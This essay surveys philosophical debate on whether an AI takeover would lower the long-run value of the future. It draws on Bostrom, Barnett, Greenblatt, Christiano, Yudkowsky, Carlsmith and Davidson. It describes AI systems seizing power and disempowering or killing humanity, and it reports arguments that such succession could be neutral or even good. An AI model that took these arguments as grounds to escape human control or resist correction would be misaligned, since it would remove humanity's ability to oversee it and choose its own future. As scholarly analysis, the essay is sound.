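# Whether AI takeover would change the long-run value of the future, and whether the difference would last

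## The question and the terms it needs

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against humanity's will, whether or not any humans survive. People who worry about catastrophic risks often compare it to a giant asteroid impact, since either could end human history. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and ethics of AI, argues in *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on an effective altruism discussion site, that the two differ in what would exist afterwards. The asteroid he describes would kill everyone and prevent any later civilisation from arising, so nobody would ever settle the stars. AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could go on to settle the stars themselves.

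Barnett uses "replacement catastrophe" to mean a disaster that removes humanity but leaves another civilisation in its place. He returned to the idea in January 2026, and both posts grew out of a separate argument over how fast to build AI. His claim is about the billions of years after such a catastrophe. He writes that if everyone now alive died, that would be a terrible outcome for them, however well their replacements did.

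### Bostrom's argument and the premise it lacks

The reasoning Barnett has in mind comes from *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom starts from the energy and matter that go unused while space remains unsettled. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, a little more than Earth's present population. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ biological humans.

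Barnett's January 2026 post uses 10²³ as a number of future lives, but the figure is the number of people who could be alive at one time, so it is closer to a count of lives per century. A settled supercluster that lasted a billion years, or ten million centuries, would produce about 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom also gives a higher estimate of 10³⁸ lives per century, which allows for simulated minds running on computers built around stars. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reproduces a set of totals that runs from 10¹⁴ lives, for a civilisation that stays on Earth and never creates digital minds, to 10⁴⁵, for digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Bostrom thinks the exact figures hardly matter, so long as they are huge.

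Bostrom then argues that a utilitarian (roughly, someone who ranks outcomes by the total well-being in them) should care far more about whether settlement ever happens than about how soon. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even on the biological count. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to delay settlement by more than years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of failure by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the loss from delay, but according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, writers often use it for the loss from failed or flawed expansion instead. This second sense is the one that matters for takeover.

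The asteroid would destroy the whole value of the settled future, whereas a takeover would change that value only by the difference between the future humans would have guided and the one AI systems build instead. If the AI civilisation were nine-tenths as valuable as the human one, a percentage point of takeover risk would matter a tenth as much as a percentage point of asteroid risk, or as much as about a million years of delay on Bostrom's scale. If the two civilisations were equally valuable, takeover risk would not matter in this calculation, and if the AI civilisation were better, takeover would be a long-run gain. We can't tell which case is right from Bostrom's star counts, because they measure how many lives the supercluster could support, not who would live them or how well.

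Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, reasoning that any civilisation able to colonise the supercluster could probably also provide at least minimally good conditions. An AI civilisation may well be able to do so too, but it would also need inhabitants for whom things can go well or badly, and some inclination to make them go well.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. AI systems built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life, so a takeover followed by expansion doesn't meet the first condition. It meets the second only if the resulting future falls drastically short of what was possible. Calling such a takeover an existential risk in this sense therefore requires a judgement about how much an AI civilisation would be worth.

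So Barnett is right that the argument needs another premise, but he mostly doesn't claim that this premise is false. He grants that an AI civilisation could be far more or far less valuable than a human one, and recommends suspending judgement until there is better evidence. One commenter objected that "comparable moral value" is itself a strong claim, and that Barnett could not shift the burden of proof by calling his opponents speciesist (biased in favour of their own species).

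The commenter has a point, since suspending judgement about the difference is not the same as judging it to be zero, and great uncertainty is compatible with very different expected values. If the AI future is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as the human one, the two futures have the same expected value. If it is equally likely to be worth nothing or exactly as much as the human one, takeover loses half the value in expectation.

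### What counts as a takeover

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates the claim that AI systems will become very powerful from the claim that humans will lose power, and asks what would connect them. He distinguishes power-to from power-over. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and her patients gain years of healthy life. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and when someone holds it illegitimately, someone else loses out. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. The argument for human disempowerment also needs the claim that AI systems would acquire or use their resources at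 humanity's expense.

Bales then distinguishes three ways humans could lose. AI systems might hold illegitimate control over people (domination), leave them unable to build decent day-to-day lives (incapacitation), or take away humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement bears most directly on the long-run future.

Humanity could be disenfranchised without going extinct. Bales describes a case in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave Earth alone out of some small concern for humans, or because humans hold weapons that would make an attack not worthwhile. The difference between this outcome and extinction is enormous for the people on Earth but may be slight for the total value of the future, because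 humanity would hold only one of the Milky Way's rocky, potentially habitable planets. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of well over 250 million such planets.

A takeover need not lead to a flourishing AI civilisation either, or to any civilisation at all. Bales stresses the difference between narrowly scoped goals, such as advising on one stock trade within the next minute, and broadly scoped ones, which apply over long periods and large scales. Systems with only narrow goals would have little reason to direct civilisation, let alone to fill a galaxy. Barnett's picture of AI systems settling space needs at least some of them to have broad goals, and if they didn't, the aftermath could look a good deal like the aftermath of the asteroid. (Bales himself regards the case for expecting radical disempowerment as speculative. How likely a takeover is, and what it would be worth, are independent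 questions.)

Even the futures in which AI systems do expand vary widely. Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* points out that "AI" might mean machine-learning software, emulations of human brains, or humans who have gradually upgraded themselves until they are mostly artificial. Their power could be partial or total, and they could exercise it in a democratic or totalitarian way. This could also vary from place to place, particularly after large-scale expansion into space, when distant regions would eventually lose all causal contact with each other. "The value of an AI future" is therefore shorthand for the average value of many possible futures, weighted by how likely each is.

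Some of Vinding's cases aren't AI takeovers. In a human-guided future, humans, or successors they chose on purpose, keep decisive control. That includes a future in which people slowly and willingly turn themselves into machines. It also includes one in which a dictator uses AI to seize power over everybody else, because a human still decides, even though nearly all of humanity is disempowered. The two futures differ in who holds control and how they got it, not in whether those in control are biological. Bostrom's larger estimate already assumes a human future filled with simulated minds, and Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Their definition, read generously, could cover AI systems that took power by force, so their population figures don't by themselves favour either future.

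### Three comparisons

Let H be the value of the human-guided future, A the value of the future after AI takeover, and E the value of an empty universe. The value difference is H − A, which may be positive, negative or zero. Two other comparisons are easy to confuse with it. H − E is what humanity's future is worth compared with nothing, and it is the quantity in Bostrom's argument. A − E is what an AI civilisation would be worth compared with nothing. The three are linked:

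H − E = (H − A) + (A − E)

Showing that the left-hand side is astronomically large leaves open how that total divides between the two terms on the right. Some invented values for A, with H set at 100 and E at 0, illustrate the possibilities.

| AI future | Human control against empty universe (H − E) | Takeover against empty universe (A − E) | Human control against takeover (H − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
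| Nearly as good as the human one (A = 90) | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Better than the human one (A = 120) | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| Busy but worthless (A = 0) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Mostly suffering (A = −50) | 100 | −50 | 150 |

The first column of numbers is the same in every row, so work on the size of the future cannot settle the matter. Takeover is exactly as bad as the asteroid only in the row where the AI future is worth nothing. If that future consists mostly of suffering, takeover is worse.

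Much of the disagreement in the comments on Barnett's post comes from confusing these comparisons. Barnett's claim that AI systems could fill the universe with beings capable of creating vast moral value is about A − E. One commenter replies that AI systems won't care about the same things as humans, and that the universe will be worse for it by human standards, which is a claim about H − A. Both could be true, because an AI civilisation might be worth an astronomical amount and still be worth a tenth of what humans would have achieved.

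### Whether there is a difference, and whether it lasts

The remaining questions are whether the future after takeover would differ in value from the human-guided future and, if so, whether the difference would last.

Applying Bostrom's arithmetic again shows that the second question, whether the difference would last, matters as much as the first. Suppose, as before, that the AI civilisation is worth nine-tenths of the human one, and that a settled universe produces value at a steady rate. If the gap persists for a billion years, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth a million years of delay. If the same gap closes after the first thousand years of settlement, that reduction is worth one year of delay. Barnett's further claim that preventing a takeover only delays it also bears on duration, because a later takeover would end whatever difference the prevention had made.

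This section also distinguishes actual differences, which exist whether or not anyone can foresee them, from predictable differences, whose direction we have reason to expect now. Suppose a commuter can catch either of two trains, and on one of them she will sit next to the person she later marries. Her choice makes an actual and lasting difference, because it changes the next fifty years of her life. But on the platform she has no reason to think that either train leads to the better life, so the difference can't help her choose. She may also know that the second train usually runs late. That difference is predictable, but it will have stopped mattering by the evening.

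A difference between two futures matters to a decision only if it is predictable. Greaves and MacAskill make the same restriction when they define strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Their thesis concerns an option's value given the information available at the time of choice, and isn't directly about the effects that in fact follow. The futures with and without AI takeover could therefore differ enormously for billions of years without giving anyone a reason to prefer one of them, if nobody could tell which was better.

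An event's effect on value washes out when the effect, or our ability to foresee it, shrinks until it no longer matters to a decision. Some authors use the term more narrowly. Harris's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *The scope of longtermism* uses "washing out" only for effects that persist but that we may be unable to predict, and "rapid diminution" for effects that may simply not persist. Webb's *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (2021) is also concerned with prediction. The stakes may grow as we look further ahead while predictability declines, and if it declines fast enough, perhaps the near-term consequences should decide the choice.

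The broad sense is useful for takeover because the long-run argument would fail if either the two futures grew alike or we couldn't foresee which would be better. These two failures call for different evidence. Whether the futures grow alike depends on how civilisations develop, even if nobody is able to find out. Whether we can foresee which is better depends partly on what we know, so further study might improve our foresight, but it couldn't restore a difference that had faded.

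## Moral arguments about the worth of an AI civilisation

Whether H and A differ depends partly on what AI systems would do with the universe and partly on what we count as valuable. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett asks what different moral views imply about unaligned AIs, meaning systems that don't share human preferences. He thinks total utilitarianism, the view behind Bostrom's argument, gives no clear reason to prefer a future that follows human wishes. If he is right, the difference between H and A could be positive or negative, and might well be close to zero.

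### Barnett's argument from impartiality

Hedonistic utilitarians count conscious pleasure and pain, and preference utilitarians count how far beings get what they want. Neither group cares whose pleasures or preferences these are. Barnett therefore argues that aligning an AI system to want what humans want changes its preferences but doesn't obviously add any happy or satisfied beings to the universe.

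This reasoning would fail if unaligned AIs were less likely to be conscious, but Barnett doubts that they are. A paperclip maximiser (a standard example of a misaligned AI, which turns everything it can into paperclips) might take conscious satisfaction in each new paperclip, much as a person does in a luxury wristwatch. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although octopuses and humans share almost no brain structures and their last common ancestor, a primitive flatworm, lived more than 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, consciousness evolved at least twice and probably isn't very rare. Leading theories of consciousness also tend to describe ways of processing information rather than anything specific to living tissue. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its contents to many specialised processes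 at once. A machine could do something similar whether or not it shared human goals.

Someone could accept all this and still expect aligned AIs to create more conscious beings, because some humans want more of them to exist. Barnett finds this objection more plausible but still weak, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures as a means to something else, such as meat. Most people want to leave wild habitats alone, whereas a total utilitarian might prefer to cover some of them with data centres full of happy minds. AI systems also learn largely from human writing, so unaligned ones would probably pick up many human moral concepts even if they didn't end up with human preferences. They might be either more utilitarian than people or less so.

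Barnett also expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. The AI workers who supply them would then be conscious or not depending mainly on which kind is cheaper to run. An AI civilisation would face much the same costs, so he sees no reason to expect less consciousness in it.

Barnett needs these further claims because impartiality alone doesn't imply rough equality. A total utilitarian doesn't care whose preferences are satisfied, but cares a great deal how many satisfied beings there are, and that number depends on what the preferences are for. If a single mind wants paperclips and fills a galaxy with them, there is only one satisfied mind, whereas a civilisation that wanted company could fill the same galaxy with trillions of satisfied minds.

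Barnett considers two other moral views. Species preservationists think the survival of the human species matters most. Others care mainly about people who are alive now or soon will be. His verdicts are about work on aligning AI. The signs in the last column below follow from these verdicts if aligned AI would keep humans in control and unaligned AI would take over.

| Moral view | Barnett's verdict on aligning AI | Sign of H − A |
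|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unknown, perhaps near zero |
| Species preservationism | Clearly valuable | Positive if takeover ends the species |
| Concern for people now alive | Clearly valuable | Positive at first, silent about the far future |

A species preservationist would accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing, and billions of early deaths, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett rejects this view as speciesist. But the view doesn't imply that every AI takeover would be bad. In the case Bales describes, people keep a flourishing Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. The human species survives, so a species preservationist has little reason to regret losing the rest of the galaxy.

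People who care mainly about those now alive have an obvious reason to fear a takeover that kills everyone, but it says nothing about the following billion years. (Barnett thinks this view also counts against slowing AI down if the risk of extinction is below about one in three, because delay would cost the living longer and richer lives. He draws on models by the economist Chad Jones, whose results vary greatly with how quickly extra wealth stops adding to well-being.)

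In the discussion of his 2025 post, Barnett argues that most people don't care about the species as such. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens colonise the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies painfully, and then an unrelated set of biological humans takes over. He suspects most people would choose the utopia, and he is surely right. But the species survives only in the future where everyone alive today suffers terribly, so the example can only show that people don't value its survival above everything else. A fairer test would give everyone alive today the same life in both futures and vary only who comes afterwards.

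### Value created on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2024 post that Barnett had mostly discussed the wrong source of value. Greenblatt expects the vast majority of value to come from agents who are trying to create it, and very little to come from AI workers who happen to be conscious while they produce something else. A dairy farm contains some happy cows, but someone who wanted as many happy cows as possible would build something quite different. An agent that designs minds to have excellent lives could produce far more well-being from the same computation than one that designs them to work cheaply. On this view, the value of the future depends mainly on who reflects on their values and what they then do with their resources.

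If Greenblatt is right, the rarity of utilitarians matters less than Barnett supposes. Greenblatt imagines that 10% of people, weighted by resources, want to use computation to do good on a vast scale, while the other 90% compete for status. Suppose, to extend his example, that everyone starts with a proportional share of the universe's computing capacity and of its status goods, such as land on Earth and the best-looking stars. The altruists then begin with 10% of each. The status-seekers have little use for computation, so they will sell their share cheaply.

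- If they sell all of it for the altruists' tenth of the status goods, the altruists end up with 100% of the computation.
- If they sell half of it, the altruists end up with 10% + 45% = 55%.
- If nobody trades, the altruists keep their 10%.

The example depends on secure property rights, contracts that hold across enormous distances, and computation not becoming a status good. Greenblatt thinks computation is unlikely to become a status good, though he admits that fashion could make it one. If that happened, someone who wanted to live in a simulated palace with a billion admirers would bid against the altruists and raise the price of computation.

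An AI civilisation might also contain altruists who could buy computation in the same way, so trade doesn't favour humans by itself. But trade makes the presence of altruists more important than their numbers. Suppose that even a small minority can buy most of the computation, that we know 1% of humans would do so, and that an AI civilisation has a one-in-ten chance of being 20% altruist and otherwise contains no altruists. The AI civilisation is more altruistic on average (2% against 1%), but nine times out of ten nobody in it wants to buy computation for this purpose, so its expected value is only about a tenth of the human one. Barnett's suggestion that AIs could be more utilitarian than people is therefore a weaker reply than it looks, because it would need to be likely that at least some AIs are utilitarian.

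Barnett objected that happiness counts equally whatever the motive behind it, so an AI that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much to the total as one that gives the same experience to someone else. Greenblatt replied that around 10¹⁰ selfish humans can enjoy only a limited amount, whereas an altruist can keep creating new beings until the computation runs out. Barnett pointed out that a small, rich human population might then be worse than a huge population of poorer AIs. Greenblatt thought the value of both would be negligible compared with whatever altruists made on purpose.

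Greenblatt also expects agents to disagree about which experiences are good. He suggests that one agent could easily judge another's efforts to be worth a hundredth as much as its own per unit of computation. In that case, humans who used a tenth of the available computation well would create ten times as much value as AI systems that used all of it on something slightly off.

Another commenter used a toy model to make a related point. Suppose that a million value systems are compatible with human moral concepts, and that humanity holds a thousand of them, each with equal influence. If yours is one of the thousand, it has a weight of one in a thousand in a human-guided future. If AI systems' values are instead drawn at random from the million, its expected weight is one in a million, however many are drawn, because a larger draw is more likely to include your values but leaves them a smaller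 share.

Barnett replied that utilitarianism is a simple idea, like building pyramids, that many civilisations might hit upon without unusual luck. He thinks humans aren't unusually keen on creating good experiences, so he sees no reason to expect AIs to be less keen. The commenter thought some humans became utilitarians partly because the idea is simple, but also because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and AI systems may lack some of these.

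Barnett also compared takeover with the replacement of one human generation by the next. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and their successors will hold different values. Utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 years ago, so it may not last among humans either. This is a good reason to doubt that H will reflect anyone's present values very closely. It doesn't show that AI values would be equally distant, because each human generation has the same kind of body as the last and grows up in the culture its predecessors left. In the toy model, AI values are independent of the values humans hold. If the two are strongly correlated, much of the thousandfold advantage disappears.

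Greenblatt thinks the value difference is positive. He expects thoughtful humans to reach views fairly close to his own if they reflect for long enough, and he expects training to give AI systems odder, more specific values. He didn't defend either expectation at length, and said his comments weren't meant to make the full case for human control.

### Christiano's search for good successors

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes and disagrees with, asked in a 2018 essay which unaligned AIs we should be content to leave in charge of the universe. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks these people are comparing AI systems to children, and that corporations would be just as accurate a comparison. AIs might spread across the stars making some strange machine version of art, like automated children,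 or maximising something like profit, like an automated PepsiCo. He doesn't think either analogy settles the matter.

Christiano distinguishes between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI that wants good things. An AI could deserve kind treatment and still do nothing worthwhile if it controlled a galaxy. For the long run, he cares mostly about what the AI wants, because that would determine what happens beyond our solar system. He worries that people will confuse the two, particularly since companies will be able to build AIs that are very good at attracting sympathy.

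Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If the aligned future (H) is worth 100 and an empty universe 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be at least 90% as good as the aligned future. He guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AI in general might recover only about 25% of the expected value that people lose by building it, though he said that more thought could take the figure to zero or above 90%. If we put this guess on the same scale, the value difference is about 75.

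To argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano describes a deliberately strange way of making one. Developers simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation. Shortly before the simulated people catch up with our technology, the developers show them the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own planet and receive another's. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better than every civilisation taking a 10% risk of extinction.

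Less generous civilisations could exploit the arrangement by keeping their own planets and accepting new ones as well. So the developers first test whether the simulated people would hand over control in the same position, and release only those who would. If one civilisation in ten passes, the developers must simulate ten on average to find one they can release. Christiano calls the plan insane and hideously intractable. One commenter added that predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI.

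The thought experiment makes it hard to insist that only humans could run a good future. It is much less informative about takeover by the systems companies build, because the simulated people evolved on a planet like ours, had parents, felt pain, and passed a test of generosity before they were released.

Christiano still prefers aligned AI to an AI that would probably be a good successor, because people who keep control can think for longer before making an irreversible choice. If they eventually decide that some other kind of mind should succeed humanity, they can create it.

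### Whether value is fragile

Greenblatt's figure of a hundredth is mild compared with the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. On this view, the value difference is positive and nearly as large as H. He doesn't object to a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand, which is what he expects if things go right, but he thinks the future will be dull and pointless if the inheritance breaks.

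Yudkowsky asks us to imagine minds with almost all of human value and one piece missing. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might care about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, and not about whether it had really done so, and would spend eternity enjoying feelings that corresponded to nothing. A third might make real discoveries but have no interest in subjective experience, so that nobody would be there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last mind is possible.)

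Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored, because an efficient agent explores only while exploring is worthwhile and then keeps repeating the best option it has found. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake a peculiarity that evolution gave to humans. More generally, he thinks valuable things come into existence because some agent values them and acts to create them, a premise Greenblatt shares.

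On this account, value is more like a product than a sum. Suppose a future has ten important features, each scored from 0 to 1. If its value is the average of the scores, losing one feature completely removes a tenth of the value. If its value is the product, losing one removes all of it, and a future that scores 0.9 on all ten is worth only about 0.35. Yudkowsky claims that more than one feature is essential in this way, but not that all of them are.

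In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a more general argument. The best candidate he knows of is extremal Goodhart, a version of the principle that a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises hard for the measure. Among ordinary dinners, the sweeter ones might tend to be tastier, but the sweetest possible dinner is a bowl of sugar. Similarly, a slightly wrong set of values may agree with the right one in familiar situations, but diverge from it in the far larger space of possibilities that a superintelligent optimiser searches. The best outcome according to the wrong values might then be no better, according to the right ones, than an outcome picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, and says that we need to know much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

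He then applies the argument to people. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a life of bliss inside a simulation. Yudkowsky seems to think that either would destroy nearly all value, so if these friends kept their views after reflection, they would be paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to remove suffering, have similar bodies, educations and habits of thought. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about what perfect happiness is. Selfish people's values differ even more, since each person wants good things for themselves.

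Taken to its conclusion, Yudkowsky's argument implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, including their own later self, whose values might change after something as minor as reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion, and thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he points out that defenders of the argument have to explain why it applies to AI systems but not to other people. They could say that humans would converge on similar values if they reflected, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

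His challenge makes it harder to infer a large value difference from the fragility of value. If value is so fragile that small disagreements between humans ruin it, then H, like A, is close to zero from any one person's point of view, and H − A is small. If value is robust enough to survive moderate disagreement, H may be high, but an AI trained on human writing may also fall within the tolerable range. H − A is nearly as large as H only if human disagreements are small enough to leave most of the value intact and AI values are different enough to destroy it. That could easily be true, since AI systems differ from people in far more ways than people differ from each other. But it depends on how far apart these particular kinds of mind are, which the general fragility of value doesn't establish.

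In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Such fragility also matters less if nobody optimises the whole universe alone. If a hundred groups with slightly different ideas of happiness divide the universe equally, each gets a hundredth of what it wanted, even if it considers everyone else's share worthless, whereas if one group takes everything, the other ninety-nine get nothing. A human-guided future with many centres of power therefore has some protection against losing everything of value that a human dictatorship lacks. An AI civilisation could have the same protection if its members had different values and at least some of those values were worth satisfying.

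### Consciousness and suffering

A civilisation without consciousness could still build, trade and explore, but a hedonistic utilitarian would value it no more than an empty universe, so the value difference would equal H. Some preference utilitarians would disagree, because they think a being's preferences can matter even if it feels nothing. In the exchange that followed his 2024 post, Barnett considers someone who is certain that humans are conscious and 70% confident that unaligned AIs would be. If the two futures were otherwise equally good, with H at 100, A would be 70. For A to equal H, a conscious AI future would have to be worth about 143. Barnett thinks it might be, because artificial minds could hold more value per unit of energy or matter than human brains do.

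The calculation leaves out the possibility that a human-guided future might also consist mostly of digital minds, as in Bostrom's larger estimate. If machines can't be conscious, a galaxy that people fill with simulated descendants will be as empty of conscious experience as one filled with AI systems. Human control helps only if people learn in time whether machines can be conscious, and care about the answer. They have some reason to investigate, because they know from their own case that experience matters to them. AI systems that felt nothing might have no such reason, though they could still create conscious beings if their goals called for it.

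People with suffering-focused views, who give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, would compare human and AI civilisations mainly by how much suffering each would cause. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps guide behaviour, and a superintelligent AI might build vast numbers of worker systems that feel pain for the same reason. Humans evolved to feel empathy for one another partly because they had to live together, but an AI with no rivals might never have needed empathy. If such an AI were merely indifferent to suffering, it could cause far more of it than a human civilisation whose members wanted to help each other, and the value difference would then be positive.

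But people who hold these views also have reason to worry about human control. Most people eat meat, even though many dislike the suffering involved. Barnett has argued elsewhere that people usually act on their selfish preferences when these conflict with their altruistic ones. If AI workers were more productive when they could suffer, people with aligned AI might tolerate that suffering. An aligned AI that cared only about humans might also ignore suffering in other kinds of mind.

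The sign of H − A can also reverse. Suppose someone counts only suffering, and the human-guided future contains a little of it, for a value of −5, while the AI future contains no conscious beings and so has a value of 0. H − A is then −5, and the takeover is an improvement by this person's standards. They would rank Yudkowsky's dull universe of paperclips close to the best outcome, although a hedonistic utilitarian would rank it close to the worst. If the paperclip factories ran on suffering workers, it could be the worst outcome for both.

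### Arguments for AI succession

A few people go further than Barnett and would welcome AI systems replacing humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), describes future robots as humanity's offspring, which will inherit our civilisation and outgrow it. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should arrange for our own extinction so that they could have the Earth's resources.

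Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has imagined AI systems killing everyone, asked "is it so bad?", and called it arrogant to think that the human form should last for ever. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also cite a *New York Times* report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a speciesist for favouring humans over digital life.

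These positions have different implications for takeover. Shiller proposes that humans deliberately replace themselves with successors designed to have good lives. This would be a human-guided future, so if he is right, it would increase H. He gives no reason to expect that AI systems that seized power would have equally good lives or create such lives for others. Moravec's hopes bear more directly on A. If whatever matters about humanity passes to its machines, as it passes from parents to children, the value difference is close to zero, and if the machines improve on what they inherit, it is negative. Sutton's remark suggests something similar, and assumes that humans also replaced earlier forms of life and that this was no great loss. But one can accept that humans needn't be the last intelligent beings and still care a great deal about who comes next.

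Yudkowsky and Soares agree with much of the moral outlook behind these arguments. They say they care about minds that run on transistors and minds with values nothing like their own, and they want humanity to build superintelligent AI one day. They reject takeover because they expect it to defeat those hopes. A superintelligent AI might not be conscious, and even if it were, they think it unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds don't value diversity, so an AI with the power to dominate would probably leave no room for anyone else. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, because people who want many kinds of mind to thrive can't give absolute power to one that would prevent the others from existing.

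Soares illustrates the fear with a parable in which an AI trained to predict text becomes superintelligent, burns every human being for fuel and takes apart one star after another. It fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures move in ways that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. The shows are complex, since no two puppets speak alike, but the AI feels nothing and nobody is watching.

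The parable illustrates how Barnett's hope that AIs trained on human data would share human moral concepts could fail. A system could reproduce the outward features of human life and have no interest in whether anyone enjoys it. But Soares stipulates that his AI is unconscious and that its drives have diverged from anything people care about, so the story isn't evidence that either is likely. The fact that most possible minds lack cosmopolitan values is also weak evidence, because developers don't pick minds at random. The preferences that current models show are better evidence about the kind of minds developers produce.

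Soares's AI also burns the children of young alien civilisations, a harm that the comparison with an empty universe leaves out. If other civilisations exist or would later arise within its reach, an expanding AI with worthless goals destroys their futures as well as ours, whereas an asteroid that killed all humans would not affect them. A − E is then negative even if the AI civilisation contains no suffering. Human settlers might displace aliens too, so the effect on H − A depends on whether humans or the AI would be more willing to leave inhabited stars alone.

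Yudkowsky and Soares propose that humanity stop building superintelligence until it understands much more about what it is creating, and then decide what sorts of minds should share the future. Greenblatt drew a similar conclusion from Barnett's own premises. If humans are likely to waste the universe on private consumption, and AI systems might do no better, then Barnett should be excited about persuading humanity to hand most of its resources to a carefully designed successor with broadly acceptable moral views. Humans would still guide that future, and by Barnett's standards it could be much better than either default.

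Human control has an advantage under nearly every view that allows for good AI successors, because people who remain in charge can still hand over to AI later, whereas humans can no longer correct a bad choice after a takeover. The value of this option depends on whether people would ever use it, and use it well. If Barnett is right that people with aligned AI would mostly enrich themselves, they might keep control of the stars for ever while doing very little with them.

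## What the conduct of AI systems and of people suggests

How good a future would be depends largely on what the agents in control want, and how people and AI systems behave now is some evidence of that. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note for the nonprofit Forethought, Davidson (2025) compares an AI takeover with one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize control of the world. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the note rough.

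His comparison covers only part of the value difference, because a human dictatorship is one kind of human-guided future, and probably one of the worse kinds. Suppose a human-guided future is worth 100 if many people share power and 30 if one person seizes it, while a future under AI takeover is worth 40. AI takeover is then better than human takeover, but if one in five human-guided futures is a dictatorship, H averages 86 and H − A is 46.

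### The agents who would actually seize power

Davidson first compares the average AI system with the average person. He thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards, partly because evolution favored selfishness when our ancestors could get away with it. Developers, by contrast, reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. Davidson finds current models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

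But the relevant comparison is between the humans who would seize power and the AI systems that would, and neither group is a random sample. Davidson thinks this selection makes AI look worse, because we know much less about how AI values will turn out. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose we score values by human moral standards. Humans average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60, with a standard deviation of 30. If only agents who score below 30 would seize power, the humans who do so average about 26 and the AI systems about 14.

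Davidson then qualifies this account of selection, because whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its respect for the law, for property and for other people's freedom, and only partly on what it would like to do with the universe. An agent with excellent aims and no scruples might take over to achieve those aims. If scruples and aims were unrelated, the AI systems that took over would still average 60 and the humans 50. Davidson expects some connection, since developers who failed to make an AI accept correction have probably failed to give it good aims too. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on this correlation, which nobody has measured.

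Selection also makes humans look worse. Davidson expects a would-be dictator to score highly on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Such a person might torture enemies out of revenge or sadism, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. But people often behave badly to get ahead, and a dictator with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less need to. Davidson also thinks competence matters a lot. A superintelligent AI should avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from rivals, but he accepts that a human who followed AI advice could avoid them equally well.

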